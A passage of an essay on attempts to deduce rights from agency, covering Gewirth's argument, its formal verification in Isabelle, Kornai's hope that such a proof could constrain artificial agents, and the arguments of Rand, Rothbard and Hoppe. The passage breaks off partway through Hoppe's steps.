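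Beyleveld concedes that Williams's main objection defeats the argument Williams describes, but denies that this argument is Gewirth's. In his view, Albert claims rights because he *must accept*, on pain of misunderstanding what it is to be an agent, that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being, not simply because he needs them. His needs determine what he claims rights to, but the requirement to claim them applies to him as an agent. It applies to Brenda in exactly the same way, so she and Albert have the same reason, not merely parallel ones, and Albert has to regard it as authoritative in her case too.

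Most of Gewirth's critics do overlook this distinction, but it may not close the gap. Albert and Brenda share the requirement that each agent ought to defend *its own* freedom and well-being. Albert can accept this as a universal truth about agents, accept that Brenda is right to follow it, and still have no reason to help her. In the shipwreck, each swimmer has the same reason to grab the lifebelt, but knowing this gives neither a reason to hand it over.

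Beyleveld replies that if Albert interferes with Brenda, he makes it impossible for her to do what he admits she ought to do. But an earthquake could also make it impossible, and then we would say only that she no longer ought to defend what she cannot keep. Colin Davies suggested in 1975 that an egoist could say the same about his own interference. Beyleveld considers an earthquake different because it has no will. When Albert robs Brenda, on this view, he puts his will above hers in a matter where he has already had to accept that hers is supreme. But Albert only had to accept that Brenda need not defend herself if she doesn't want to. The egoist rejects the further claim that nobody else may override her.

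Andrew Chitty raises a subtler version of the same worry in *Protagonist and Subject in Gewirth's Argument for Human Rights* (2008). He defends Gewirth against the most common objection, which he thinks misunderstands the argument, but points out that the prudential part works only because the person it is meant to convince is also the person it is about. Albert must care about Albert's needs. If the argument is about Brenda but still has to convince Albert, it can no longer rely on this. Beyleveld answers in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that Albert cannot understand himself as this particular agent without understanding himself as *an* agent, as Brenda also is. This is true, but Albert can know that he is one agent among many and still take a special interest in himself.

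Gewirth still has defenders at this step. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that prudence itself makes Albert identify with the role of a "generic agent", and that this gives him reason to recognise everyone's rights as well as to claim his own. This is partly right, because a prudent person protects their ability to pursue whatever they may want later, and so has to think of themselves in fairly general terms. But the purposes they are protecting are still their own.

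The argument is much stronger for people who already believe in equality. Suppose Albert accepts, for whatever reason, that Brenda's need for freedom and well-being should count with him exactly as his own does. This belief supplies the missing bridge premise, impartiality. Albert has to agree that he ought to defend his own freedom and well-being unless he is willing to lose them. He must therefore also accept the Principle of Generic Consistency, that he ought to defend Brenda's unless *she* is willing to lose them.

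Beyleveld applies Gewirth's argument to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which proclaims that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. He argues that it would be insincere to declare that people have a right to do something and then deny them a right to the means of doing it. Because freedom and well-being are means to doing anything, he concludes that whoever accepts the Declaration must accept rights to both. An opponent of positive rights will object that a right to do something does not entail a right to be given the means. Most people think that everyone has a right to publish a newspaper, but hardly anyone thinks that the neighbours therefore owe them a printing press. Still, for someone who shares the premise of complete impartiality, Gewirth's list of what agents need gives "equal rights" a definite content, which the bare idea of equality does not.

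### From "must accept" to "true"

Gewirth repeatedly says that an agent must accept something "on pain of self-contradiction". In *On Pain of Self-Contradiction?* (2017), Reinmuth examines the rules needed to link contradiction to an obligation to accept something. Under one of these rules, we must accept the simple and direct consequences of whatever we must accept. Reinmuth argues that this rule does not follow from the demand to avoid contradicting oneself, even though it seems harmless.

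Suppose Albert believes that every house with an alarm has a control box, and that Brenda's house has an alarm, but has never put the two beliefs together. He has missed an obvious conclusion, which may do him serious harm, but he hasn't contradicted himself, as he would if he went on to say that Brenda's house has no control box. He can avoid contradiction without accepting every consequence of his beliefs, as long as he doesn't deny any of them.

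Golding's amoralist exploits this gap. The proof by contradiction shows at most that Albert cannot accept that other people may take away his freedom. The proof needs an extra rule to show that he must accept that they ought not to take it away.

Reinmuth thinks such rules make better sense as rules of discussion. If Albert grants some premises in a debate and then refuses to accept what obviously follows, his opponent can fairly complain. But then Albert has broken a rule of debate, which needs its own justification. On this view, Gewirth's method depends on norms about how people ought to reason with one another, and an agent who acts alone and never argues might have no reason to follow them.

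*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a 2020 defence of Gewirth, rejects this line of criticism. It says that asking whether each claim follows deductively from the one before is an "evasion", because the right question is whether you must accept the claim as true. That is a fair description of the method, but "must" then needs an explanation other than deduction. Beyleveld's explanation is that an agent who rejects the "oughts" in the argument misunderstands what it is to be an agent. He says these "oughts" are not logical ones, and he regrets having sometimes written "logically required" in his 1991 book.

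This explanation fits the early steps well. The burglar who ignores the only window does seem not to understand what he is trying to do. It is harder to say this of a burglar who plans carefully, protects his own health and liberty, and doesn't believe in rights, because he appears to understand acting as well as anyone, even if he is wicked.

Even if every agent did have to accept the principle, it might still be false. Similarly, perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming that they have more than one option, even though sometimes only one is open. Gewirth answers that a rational agent ought to do what it is justified in thinking it ought to do, and that it is justified in thinking whatever it logically must accept. This is reasonable as a guide to conduct. If Albert can't coherently reject Brenda's rights, he can't coherently excuse himself by saying that they might not exist. But it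 does not establish moral realism, and Beyleveld agrees that the method doesn't support moral truths that exist independently of agency. In his view, a categorical imperative could be nothing more than a principle every agent must accept.

### Why care about being an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch challenged that last claim in his 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency". Several philosophers, among them Korsgaard, had tried to derive the norms of action from what makes something an action, much as aiming at checkmate is part of what makes something a game of chess. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aims or commitments these philosophers say an agent must have. If told that he is not really acting, the shmagent can reply that he is happy to "shmact" instead. To show that he is mistaken, we would need a further reason why he ought to be an agent, and these philosophers'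 theories do not provide one.

Beyleveld replies that this objection does not apply to Gewirth's argument, because Gewirth defines an agent as a being that voluntarily pursues its own purposes. The shmagent does that too, so he is an agent, whatever he calls himself. Gewirth claimed that people who reject the Principle of Generic Consistency are agents who have misunderstood something, not that they stop being agents. The shmagent also cannot coherently ask for a reason to act while denying that he is a being that acts for reasons.

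This works as a reply to the shmagent story, because Gewirth's definition requires so little that it is hard to fall outside it. But Enoch can instead ask why Albert should care whether he misunderstands himself. Millard Shumaker made a similar complaint in 1979, arguing that the pain of self-contradiction gives people a reason to obey only if it actually deters them.

Shumaker asks too much here. A proof that Albert ought to leave Brenda's savings alone does not have to make him do so, any more than a proof in arithmetic has to stop him adding up wrongly. Beyleveld goes further and says it must be possible for Albert not to care, since it would be pointless to tell him that he ought to do something he could not fail to do. Enoch's own question remains. Even if a person agrees that they have made a mistake about themselves, we can still ask why it should count against what they want to do.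 Beyleveld thinks the question is incoherent, because anyone who asks it is already looking for reasons as an agent. Whether he is right depends on the disputed steps. If being an agent commits Albert only to looking after himself, he can take his agency fully seriously and still rob Brenda.

### Duties to oneself

Gewirth and Kant both look for a principle that binds all agents, whatever they want, but their principles differ on what people may do to themselves. Kant concludes from his Formula of Humanity that people may not maim or kill themselves for the sake of their other aims, though he allows exceptions such as losing a limb to save one's life.

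Gewirth's principle protects Albert's freedom and well-being against Brenda, but he may give them up if he chooses. He can ruin his health for the sake of a novel, or let a surgeon remove a healthy kidney for a stranger. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason* traces this difference from Kant to where each argument starts. Kant's agent must regard its own existence as an end in itself. Gewirth's agent has to accept only that it ought to defend its ability to act *unless it is willing to damage that ability*. When Albert extends this to Brenda, he must include the same condition, so he must leave her the same choice about herself. The exception is that Albert may not destroy himself in a way that does disproportionate harm to other people's freedom and well-being against their will.

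Gewirth was tempted by the idea that people have duties to themselves, and discussed it in *Reason and Morality*. Beyleveld thinks he should have resisted it, and the logic of Gewirth's argument seems to support Beyleveld, because if the first "ought" comes from the agent's own purposes, the agent can cancel it by changing them.

Kant and Gewirth also differ about freedom. Kant's argument in the *Groundwork* depends on agents assuming that they can act independently of their inclinations. Gewirth's argument, in Beyleveld's version, relies only on the ordinary difference between doing something voluntarily and being pushed. Albert can therefore follow it without first settling whether his choices had earlier causes or whether he has free will.

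## Gewirth's and Kant's arguments checked by computer

Beyleveld admits that Gewirth's central claim met "widespread scepticism", and much of the dispute is about whether one step of the argument follows from the previous one. A computer can settle that kind of question once someone has written the argument in a formal language.

A proof assistant is a program for checking such arguments. The user types in definitions, axioms and steps, and the program accepts a step only if it follows logically from what came before. It cannot check whether the axioms are true, so it would pass both arguments about Anna's book, including the one that starts from "Every act that costs its doer something is wrong". A related program, a model finder, searches for a small imaginary world in which a given list of statements is true. If it finds one, the statements don't contradict each other.

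### Gewirth in Isabelle

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated Gewirth's argument into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They added a stronger theorem in April 2019. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they explained that they wanted to show that a computer could handle an ambitious ethical theory without simplifying it beyond recognition, not to defend Gewirth.

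Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined two logics. One is José Carmo and Andrew Jones's deontic logic for conditional obligations, such as "p ought to be so, given q". The other is David Kaplan's logic of words like "I", which lets them state things from an agent's own point of view. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true no matter who says it. "I exist" is valid, even though the speaker might never have been born. They call such truths a priori and use them to represent what Gewirth called dialectically necessary.

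In words, their axioms come to this:

1. Anyone who is an agent is an agent a priori, and so from every point of view.
2. Any purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent.
3. Anything an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent.
4. Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
5. Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them.
6. Anything possible ought to be so, given that it is a priori good for some agent.
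7. If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.
8. Someone interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is not possible.

The formalization of Gewirth's argument defines an agent's right to freedom and well-being as an obligation that nobody interfere with either. The theorem is that, from every agent's point of view, every agent has this right. An ordinary laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second. The model finder Nitpick also found a model of the axioms with one individual and two possible worlds, so the axioms are consistent.

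Lines 2 and 3 are Gewirth's own premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add lines 1, 6 and 8 to make the argument valid, and line 7 is their amended version of "ought implies can".

They call line 7 "ought implies *ought to* can", and it is close to Gewirth's claim that if I ought to do something, I ought to be free to do it. The principle is plausible for duties that everyone recognises, but less so for an "ought" based on one person's aims. For example, a striker who ought to score for her team's sake needn't think that the goalkeeper ought to make it possible.

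Line 8 is an equivalence, and one direction of it is natural, since successful interference makes a thing impossible. The other direction implies that somebody is interfering with Albert whenever he cannot have his freedom and well-being, even if the cause is an earthquake. The proof uses both directions because it replaces "possible" with "nobody interferes" inside an "ought".

### A premise that proves too much

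The first "ought" enters in line 6. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they could find that would make the proof work, because it covers only things that are good for an agent almost by definition. In the logic they chose, however, it is far stronger than they intended. It yields this argument:

1. Albert could lack freedom and well-being.
2. So he ought to lack them, given that lacking them is a priori good for him.
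3. In this logic, "p ought to be so, given q" is true only if p and q could both be true. So it could be a priori that lacking them is good for him.
4. Whether something is a priori does not vary from one possible world to another. So it *is* a priori that lacking them is good for him.
5. So he ought to lack them.

The same reasoning works for anything that could be so or not so. The axioms therefore imply that Albert ought to have freedom and well-being and also that he ought not to have them. The consistency check did not detect this conflict, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows obligations to conflict.

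The published, annotated proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, starts with the assumption that I act for some purpose. The next step is that this purpose is good for me. None of the later steps that lead to my right relies on either of these, so the proof would work equally well for something that never acted, although the point of Gewirth's argument was to derive rights from action.

Replacing line 6 with an ordinary conditional seems to repair this fault: if it is a priori that something is good for an agent, and that thing could be so or not so, then it ought to be so. The argument above then fails at its second step. Albert's right still follows, but the proof now depends on the fact that he acts. Because he acts, he is an agent a priori, so it is a priori that he has some purpose that is good for him and that he needs freedom and well-being to achieve it.

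### Good for Albert, but who ought to do what?

Even after the repair, "good" in line 6 is relative to an agent, but "ought" is not. If something is necessarily good *for Albert*, then it ought to be so. One comment in the proof file reads "I ought to pursue my FWB" (freedom and well-being), on condition that I consider it a necessary good. The next comment describes an "other-directed" obligation, although the formula has changed only by losing its condition. Because the formula never specified who ought to do anything, it can be read as giving the obligation either to Albert or to everyone else.

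Golding and Williams dispute this step. Someone who thinks that Albert ought to grab the lifebelt, but not that Brenda ought to let him, will reject line 6, and the computer check does not show that this is a mistake.

Line 6 also provides the universalisation, because it covers whatever is necessarily good for *any* agent. An egoist would accept it, if at all, only for himself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that they get from "I" to everyone on purely logical grounds, which is true once line 6 is accepted.

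A Gewirthian could defend the premise by pointing out that it covers too few goods to turn every desire into a right, but that doesn't explain why Albert's needs should matter to anyone else. Beyleveld reads "ought" as relative to Albert's purposes, which would make line 6 easy to accept but would weaken the conclusion correspondingly.

The most direct defence is that regarding something as indispensable includes judging that it ought to exist, not just that one ought to pursue it. If so, Albert accepts the impersonal "ought" as soon as he recognises what he needs. But this defence relies on a claim about what valuing involves, and most people who reject Gewirth's argument also reject that claim.

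### Kant's test as a program

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) formalizes Kant's Formula of Universal Law in Isabelle, using the same deontic logic. Singh used Nitpick to show that the logic alone neither implies nor contradicts the formula, then added it as an axiom rather than deriving it. The program therefore assumes the principle that Kant tried to justify, and applies it.

A user describes a maxim by its circumstances, act and goal. In Singh's running example, these are being short of cash, falsely promising to repay a loan, and getting easy money. Singh adopts Korsgaard's reading of Kant, so a maxim is prohibited if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. The published proof concerns lies in general. For this proof, Singh defines lying as knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and makes the factual assumption that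 if everyone utters falsehoods about something, nobody will believe them. Singh also offers proofs that it is permissible to joke, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it, and to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim.

Somebody also has to word the maxim, and Singh acknowledges that the program can't tell which circumstances are morally relevant. For example, critics of Kant worry that if every man adopted the maxim of marrying a man, no more children would be born. Kantians reply that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves, but a human has to make that correction before running the program.

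Singh's proof against lying also does not rely on the premises that look most important, the definition of a lie and the assumption about trust. Singh found that the formula leads to contradictions unless it is limited to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. This rules out, for example, a maxim that tells people who are already eating breakfast to eat it. But the formal definition is much stricter. It requires that in *every* possible world the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet and the agent does not perform the act. Nobody ever adopts such a maxim, so "if everyone adopted it, it would fail" is true simply because its condition is never met. The program can therefore prove that every well-formed maxim is prohibited, including harmless ones, without using either premise. The proof that jokes are permissible is then hard to explain unless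 its own assumptions conflict.

Singh's explanation suggests a weaker condition, that the circumstances do not *always* bring the act or the goal with them. With that condition, the argument would presumably have to depend at least partly on the facts about trust.

### Would a proof bind an artificial agent?

These projects have a practical motive. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, argued that artificial agents that can reason and act on their own purposes would be bound by Gewirth's principle, provided someone could formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. Kornai wanted ethics to limit machines in the same way that mathematics prevents any machine, however intelligent, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass. Ordinary philosophical argument would not be reliable enough for this. Kornai put the error rate in published mathematics and physics at one per million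 papers or more, and wanted no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations where human survival was at stake.

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) credit Fuenmayor and Benzmüller with the formal proof. In the talk slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) says that any agent that can reason and admits to setting its own goals is bound by the principle. Kornai adds that developers generally train language models not to admit this.

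The formal proof does not satisfy Kornai's condition that the derivation rely on no further axioms, because it depends on line 6. An artificial agent could reject line 6, even in its repaired form, without contradicting itself. The formalisation adds a precise list of what the agent would have to accept.

Even a flawless proof would limit machines less than geometry does. No machine can square the circle, with or without the theorem, but a machine could prove that people have rights and then violate them. Kornai recognises this difficulty, observing that the pain of contradicting oneself is fairly mild and that people put up with it whenever they eat cheesecake against their better judgement. A machine might also fail to recognise human beings as agents. Line 1 of the formal version rules this out by assuming that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is one from everybody else's.

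Kornai hoped for a second theorem showing that any system of reasoning that outperforms others must also prove Gewirth's principle. Agents who respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage, though Kornai called this part of the proposal speculative. The 2023 paper leaves open whether a deduced principle can override an agent's drives, and proposes experiments with systems that can act only by running theorem provers.

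In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) describe a separate program that checks each critical action an AI system proposes against explicit rules before the system carries it out. The designers choose the rules, and this use of formal ethics doesn't require the AI system to be convinced of them. Gewirth's theory is one of the test cases.

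Kornai's proposal seems to conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Kornai thought Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would "trump" the thesis for agents able to understand the argument. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, cites Kornai's view as one reason the thesis needs defending. Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals.

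In one of his arguments, Armstrong imagines a machine that accurately predicts the results of any action. Anyone could connect it to a less capable agent with any goal, and the combination would pursue that goal very effectively. Someone who denies the thesis would have to say that no such machine could exist, or that it would stop predicting well when used for the wrong goal.

This is a good argument about which agents could exist. It conflicts with Gewirth's conclusion about what agents must accept only if understanding a proof guarantees acting on it, which Beyleveld denies. A follower of Gewirth can therefore agree with Armstrong that a brilliant machine might understand every step of the proof and still violate people's rights, while holding that the machine would be acting wrongly.

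## Deriving rights from life and self-ownership: Rand and Rothbard

Libertarians who hoped for a deductive ethics had a more recent model than Euclid in the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973), who set out to deduce the laws of economics from the single proposition that human beings act. He defined acting as choosing a goal and using some means to reach it. The discovery of non-Euclidean geometries had led many philosophers to regard axioms as freely chosen postulates. Mises replied in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that nobody chooses the axiom of action, because it is self-evident to every human mind.

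One easily seen consequence is that every action has an opportunity cost, because whoever acts prefers one thing to another and has to give up the less preferred. In *Human Action*, Mises (1949) compared such deductions with Pythagoras's theorem, which is already implicit in the concept of a right-angled triangle but still adds to our knowledge. With a few assumptions from experience, such as that people find work unpleasant, he and his student Murray Rothbard extended the method to prices, money and the business cycle.

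Mises did not derive rights this way. The fact that people pursue ends does not imply which ends they should pursue, and Mises denied that economics could settle even whether a man should preserve his life or abandon it. He thought seeking riches like Croesus was no more rational than seeking poverty like a Buddhist monk. In his view, an economist who calls minimum wages a bad policy means only that they defeat their advocates' purpose. Elsewhere in *Human Action*, he dismissed natural law as arbitrary, since some people deduce private property from it and others deduce the abolition of private property. He regarded right and wrong as rules that people devised so that they could cooperate.

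Rothbard kept Mises's economics but complained, in an essay on the Mises Institute's website, that his teacher was "unfortunately, an ethical relativist". Both Rothbard and Ayn Rand wanted an objective ethics to accompany that economics.

### Rand's argument from life

Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist, called her philosophy Objectivism. Rand (1964), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, starts by asking why anyone needs values at all. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

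1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being with something to gain or lose by its actions can have values.
3. Only living things face the basic alternative of existing or not existing, and they have to act to stay in existence.
4. So only living things can have values.
5. A series of goals must end in an ultimate goal, and only life is an end in itself.
6. So an organism's own life is its standard of value. Whatever furthers it is good, and whatever threatens it is bad.
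7. Human beings survive by thinking and by producing what they need.
8. So each person ought to live by reason and productive work.
9. People who live by force or fraud destroy their victims and eventually themselves, so nobody may start using force against anyone else.

Line 9 gives people rights to life, liberty and property. Rand supports line 2 by imagining an immortal robot that nothing can damage or change. She argues that it would have no interests because nothing could be for or against it. For line 7, she argues that plants and animals seek what they need automatically but people do not, since a hungry man's sensations will not show him how to plant crops or make a weapon. The standard in line 8 is survival "qua man", which means a rational being's survival over a whole lifetime, not merely staying alive.

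Rand thought this answered Hume: "The fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do." But the first four lines are about what makes values possible, and the "ought" depends on lines 5 and 6. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, Ole Martin Moen compares line 5 with Aristotle's remark that desire would be empty if we chose everything for the sake of something else. Even if Aristotle is right, this shows only that each series of goals ends somewhere. One series of a woman's goals may end in her children's happiness and another in playing the cello well.

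### Nozick's objections

The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended libertarian rights but did not think Rand had proved them. According to a hostile summary, Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), he first asks in his 1971 essay "On the Randian Argument" why someone could not program a machine to value things that make no difference to the machine itself.

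Harry Binswanger, an Objectivist philosopher, answered Nozick in a long 1977 letter, now on the website Check Your Premises. Suppose the robot collects stones into piles and leaves footprints as it goes. Binswanger asks what could make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. We can tell with a heart, because circulating blood keeps the animal alive and the sound of the heartbeat does not. This test works well for hearts, but there are other ways to identify a goal. If the robot rebuilds any pile that someone knocks over, and finds a new route when someone blocks its path to the stones, the piles look like its goal even though it gains nothing from them.

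In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, Huemer also doubts line 3, since a cloud has to keep absorbing water to continue to exist. He suspects, too, that the argument switches between two meanings of "value". To value something is roughly to think it good, which doesn't make it good.

Nozick next objects that life need not be a value even if only living things have values. Perhaps Rand assumes that having values is itself valuable, and so is anything necessary for it. But that would make cancer valuable, since nobody would value a cure for cancer if there were no cancer. If the assumption covers only what is necessary for *all* values, life qualifies, but it would also be good to be mortal, since Rand argues that an indestructible being would have no values.

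He also asks why a person should not live as a parasite. Rand says that looters succeed only "for the range of a moment", and offers any criminal or dictatorship as evidence. This evidence is weak, since Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than three decades and died of natural causes. Binswanger adds that people need general principles because they cannot foresee the results of each choice. That is a good reason for most people not to steal, but a weaker one for someone who can steal with almost no risk.

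Nozick considers another argument against parasites, that a moral rule can't be correct if it works only because other people follow a different one. Binswanger accepts it because all human beings have the same basic means of survival and so, he thinks, the same basic principles. But the parasite can reply, as Kant's liar did, that he doesn't want everyone to live as he does. If his own life is his standard, it matters to him whether other people *are* producing, not what would happen if they stopped. The argument assumes that moral rules must be universalisable, and Rand's egoism provides no basis for that assumption.

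Rand also connects self-interest with rights by claiming that people who "do not desire the unearned" have no conflicts of interest. Nozick doubts that rational people's interests always fit together. The qualification about the unearned also makes the claim less useful, because we can't tell whether Albert's desire for Brenda's savings is a desire for the unearned until we know who has a right to them, which is what Rand was trying to derive.

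### The choice to live

According to the summary, Nozick also asks why someone could not substitute death for life in Rand's argument. Binswanger replies that Rand never claimed that people ought to want to live. The choice to live is "pre-moral", and every moral requirement depends on it. He quotes a 1970 essay in which Rand wrote that if a man does not choose to live, "nature will take its course". Binswanger also agrees with Hume that ethics cannot rest on deduction alone, and says that Rand's argument depends partly on how we form the concept of value from experience. He doubts that there is a "knock-down deductive argument" for any basic philosophical principle.

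On this reading, Rand's "ought" is a hypothetical imperative, like Kant's advice about bisecting a line, and its bridge premise is that a person who chooses to live ought to do what living requires. That premise is reasonable, and it is the kind of conditional advice Mises thought economics could give, but it does not bind someone who has not chosen to live. Suppose a man has decided to die tomorrow and wants to kill an old enemy tonight. Rand would allow others to stop him by force, but her theory gives him no reason to hold back. Binswanger says that no action or values are possible without the choice to live, but this man acts when he buys a gun and watches his enemy's house, and his revenge is a value by Rand's own definition.

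Far more people want to live but do not make life their ultimate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in a passage quoted in Check Your Premises, that someone could consistently treat survival as a means to serving God. Binswanger answers that every choice affects survival, so spending time on anything that harms one's life more than it helps is destructive. This is true if life is the standard for judging harm and benefit, but the believer judges them by whether they serve God.

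Elliot Temple, an Objectivist whose emails appear with the Conjectures and Refutations summary, considers the harder case of a person who wants as much death as possible in the universe. Temple argues that this person would need space travel to reach other planets, and would therefore first need something like a million years of peace and capitalism. Almost any ambitious goal gives people a reason to stay alive and think clearly. But life is then only a means to the goal, and the reason ends when the goal no longer requires staying alive.

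Some of Rand's defenders reply that "life" in her theory means flourishing, not survival. Douglas Rasmussen, who replied to Nozick with Douglas Den Uyl in 1978, describes their view in Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010) as a life-based natural teleology, on which living things have ends by nature. This reading makes it easier to explain why a successful parasite lives badly. It also means that choosing to live is choosing a particular kind of life, which a person could refuse without wanting to die.

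### Rothbard's argument by elimination

Rothbard (1926–1995) started from ownership. Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, argues for self-ownership, the claim that each person has full and exclusive property rights in their own body, by ruling out the alternatives:

1. Either everyone fully owns their own body, or not everyone does.
2. If not everyone does, then either one class owns itself and everybody else, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone.
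3. An ethic for human beings must apply to all of them alike, and rule by one class does not.
4. If everyone owned a share of everyone, nobody could do anything without the permission of all the others, and the human race would die out.
5. So everyone fully owns their own body.

Rothbard adds that equal shares would never work in practice, because nobody can keep watch on everybody else. A few people would do the supervising and become a ruling class. In his introduction to the 1998 edition, Hoppe points out that people could not even give permission without first getting permission to use their vocal cords.

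The argument is valid, but line 2 leaves out some possibilities. George Mavrodes suggested to Rothbard that perhaps nobody owns anyone, including themselves. Rothbard replied in a footnote that ownership means control, so if nobody owned anyone, nobody would be able to do anything.

This confuses a right with a power. A wild deer can run even though nobody owns it. If ownership is only control, a slave who moves his own arms owns them to that extent, and nothing follows about how anyone should treat him. If ownership is a right, people could lack it and still move about. Mises had drawn this distinction in *The Nature of Ownership*, separating the physical "having" of goods from the legal concept of property. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that owning something means having a claim against other people, who must at least not interfere with it. Even Block, who sides with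 Rothbard against Zwolinski, calls this an important insight.

Rights over one's body can also be strong without being total. A reviewer at Econlib who finds Rothbard's three options helpful says they ignore "an infinity of hybrid scenarios". For example, everyone might have a right against assault and slavery, but also a duty to give evidence in court or to pull a drowning child out of a pond. These rules apply to everyone, and people could live under them. Rothbard answers that if having no self-ownership would kill us all, any step in that direction must be bad for us too. But eating nothing would also kill us, and eating less is not always bad for us.

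Joint ownership need not require unanimous consent, either. Thousands of shareholders can own a company and let directors run it. Most people would hate to have their bodies managed this way, but that is a moral objection, and humanity would not die out.

Rothbard also needs moral premises to eliminate the options he does consider. His example of class rule is the claim that the Hohenzollerns, the former German royal family, have a natural right to rule. He objects that a person's rank would then depend on an accident of birth. But "whoever is born a Hohenzollern may rule" can be stated as a rule for everyone, just as Sidgwick's slave-owner could cite race as the relevant difference. Excluding it requires the premise that birth is irrelevant to people's basic rights. Line 4 depends on the premise that human extinction would be bad. Both premises are very plausible, but neither follows from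 the fact that people act, and Rothbard himself accepted that the study of action rests on no value judgements. Hoppe later tried to do without such premises by arguing that anyone who denies self-ownership contradicts themselves.

### From owning oneself to owning land

Most of the disputes that interest libertarians are about property such as farms and factories, not people's bodies. To extend self-ownership to such property, Rothbard adapts an argument of Locke's. If I own myself, I own my labour, and if I mix my labour with something that nobody owns, it becomes mine. After that, others can rightfully get it only by gift or exchange. Rothbard argues that a sculptor who shapes some clay should own the statue, because the only alternatives are that some other group owns it or that everyone owns an equal share. By the same argument, a settler who clears a field should own it, because he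 has transformed the soil.

The rule limits what people can claim. Rothbard rejects what he calls the "Columbus complex", the idea that the first person to land on a continent could own all of it just by claiming it. Someone who walked around the whole continent would own at most the path.

The sculptor is Rothbard's most persuasive case, because we have assumed that the clay was his to use and nearly all of the statue's value comes from his work. The settler did not make the land, and it is unclear why working on it should give him the soil as well as the crop. In 1974 Nozick asked whether a man who pours his own tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted his juice. Someone could accept full self-ownership and still think that land belongs to everyone, so that the settler keeps his wheat but pays rent for the field. Rothbard answers that nobody used or controlled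 the land before the settler came, so nobody owned it. This answer again treats ownership as control, and it doesn't explain why the first user should gain a permanent right to exclude everyone else, which imposes a new duty on people who never agreed to it.

Rothbard would say that keeping them out doesn't reduce their freedom, because he defines freedom as the absence of interference with a person's body or *just* property. Zwolinski objects that this definition hides conflicts between freedom and property. Suppose one family was the first to farm every part of an island, and a child is later born there to parents who own nothing. She owns herself completely, but she can't stand, sleep or grow food anywhere without the family's permission. Rothbard had rejected equal shares because nobody could act under them without the consent of others, but the first-use rule leaves this girl in the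 same position.

A defender can reply that owners usually gain by trading with other people, and that the girl is free to sell her labour. In most places that would probably keep her alive. This reply makes the case for the rule depend on how well people live under it, which is how Mises thought we should judge rules of property.

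## Hoppe's argument that denying self-ownership contradicts itself

Rothbard's argument for self-ownership relied on moral premises, such as the claim that human extinction would be bad. In 1988 Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist who had trained as a philosopher, published an argument in the American magazine *Liberty* that he thought needed no such premises. According to Hoppe, anyone who argues against self-ownership accepts it by arguing.

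Rothbard was delighted with Hoppe's argument. He had told economists for over thirty years that they could not reach conclusions about policy without some ethical system, and he now said that Hoppe had proved him wrong. He praised the argument in Liberty's symposium *Breakthrough or Buncombe?* (1988), where most of the other contributors rejected it, although many of them were libertarians.

### Norms that a discussion presupposes

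A man who says "I am not speaking" commits a performative contradiction, because saying it shows that it is false. In the symposium, David Ramsay Steele points out that statements about what people should do are not refuted this way. Saying "No one ever says anything" proves it false, but someone who says "No one ever should say anything" only breaks his own rule, and people often break rules they believe in. An author could consistently argue in a book that there should be no books, if publishing it were the best way to bring that about.

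The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas thought that performative contradictions could reveal norms as well as facts if we looked at arguing instead of just speaking. To argue with someone is to try to get them to agree because the reasons are good. They held that anyone who seriously does this has implicitly accepted certain norms, such as relying on peaceful persuasion. "I convinced her by threatening her" sounds odd because a threat can make someone say they agree but can't convince them. Philosophers call this theory discourse ethics. Habermas leaves it to the people affected by a proposed norm to find out, by discussing it, whether they could all accept it, so the theory does not settle in advance who owns what.

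Habermas was also Hoppe's doctoral supervisor. Hoppe adopted the method but thought that discussion presupposes much more than a fair procedure, namely a complete system of private property.

### From arguing to owning

Hoppe (2016), in *The Ethics of Argumentation*, a lecture that restates and defends the argument, goes through roughly these steps:

1. People can decide whether a claim is justified only by arguing about it, and nobody can dispute this without arguing.
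2. Arguing is an action, and people need their bodies to do it.
3. People who argue are trying to settle a disagreement peacefully, with each of them free to reach their own conclusion.
4. So whoever argues must recognise that both sides have a right to exclusive control over their own bodies.
5. So anyone who argues that people do not own themselves commits a performative contradiction.
6. So nobody can justify a rule that conflicts with self-ownership.

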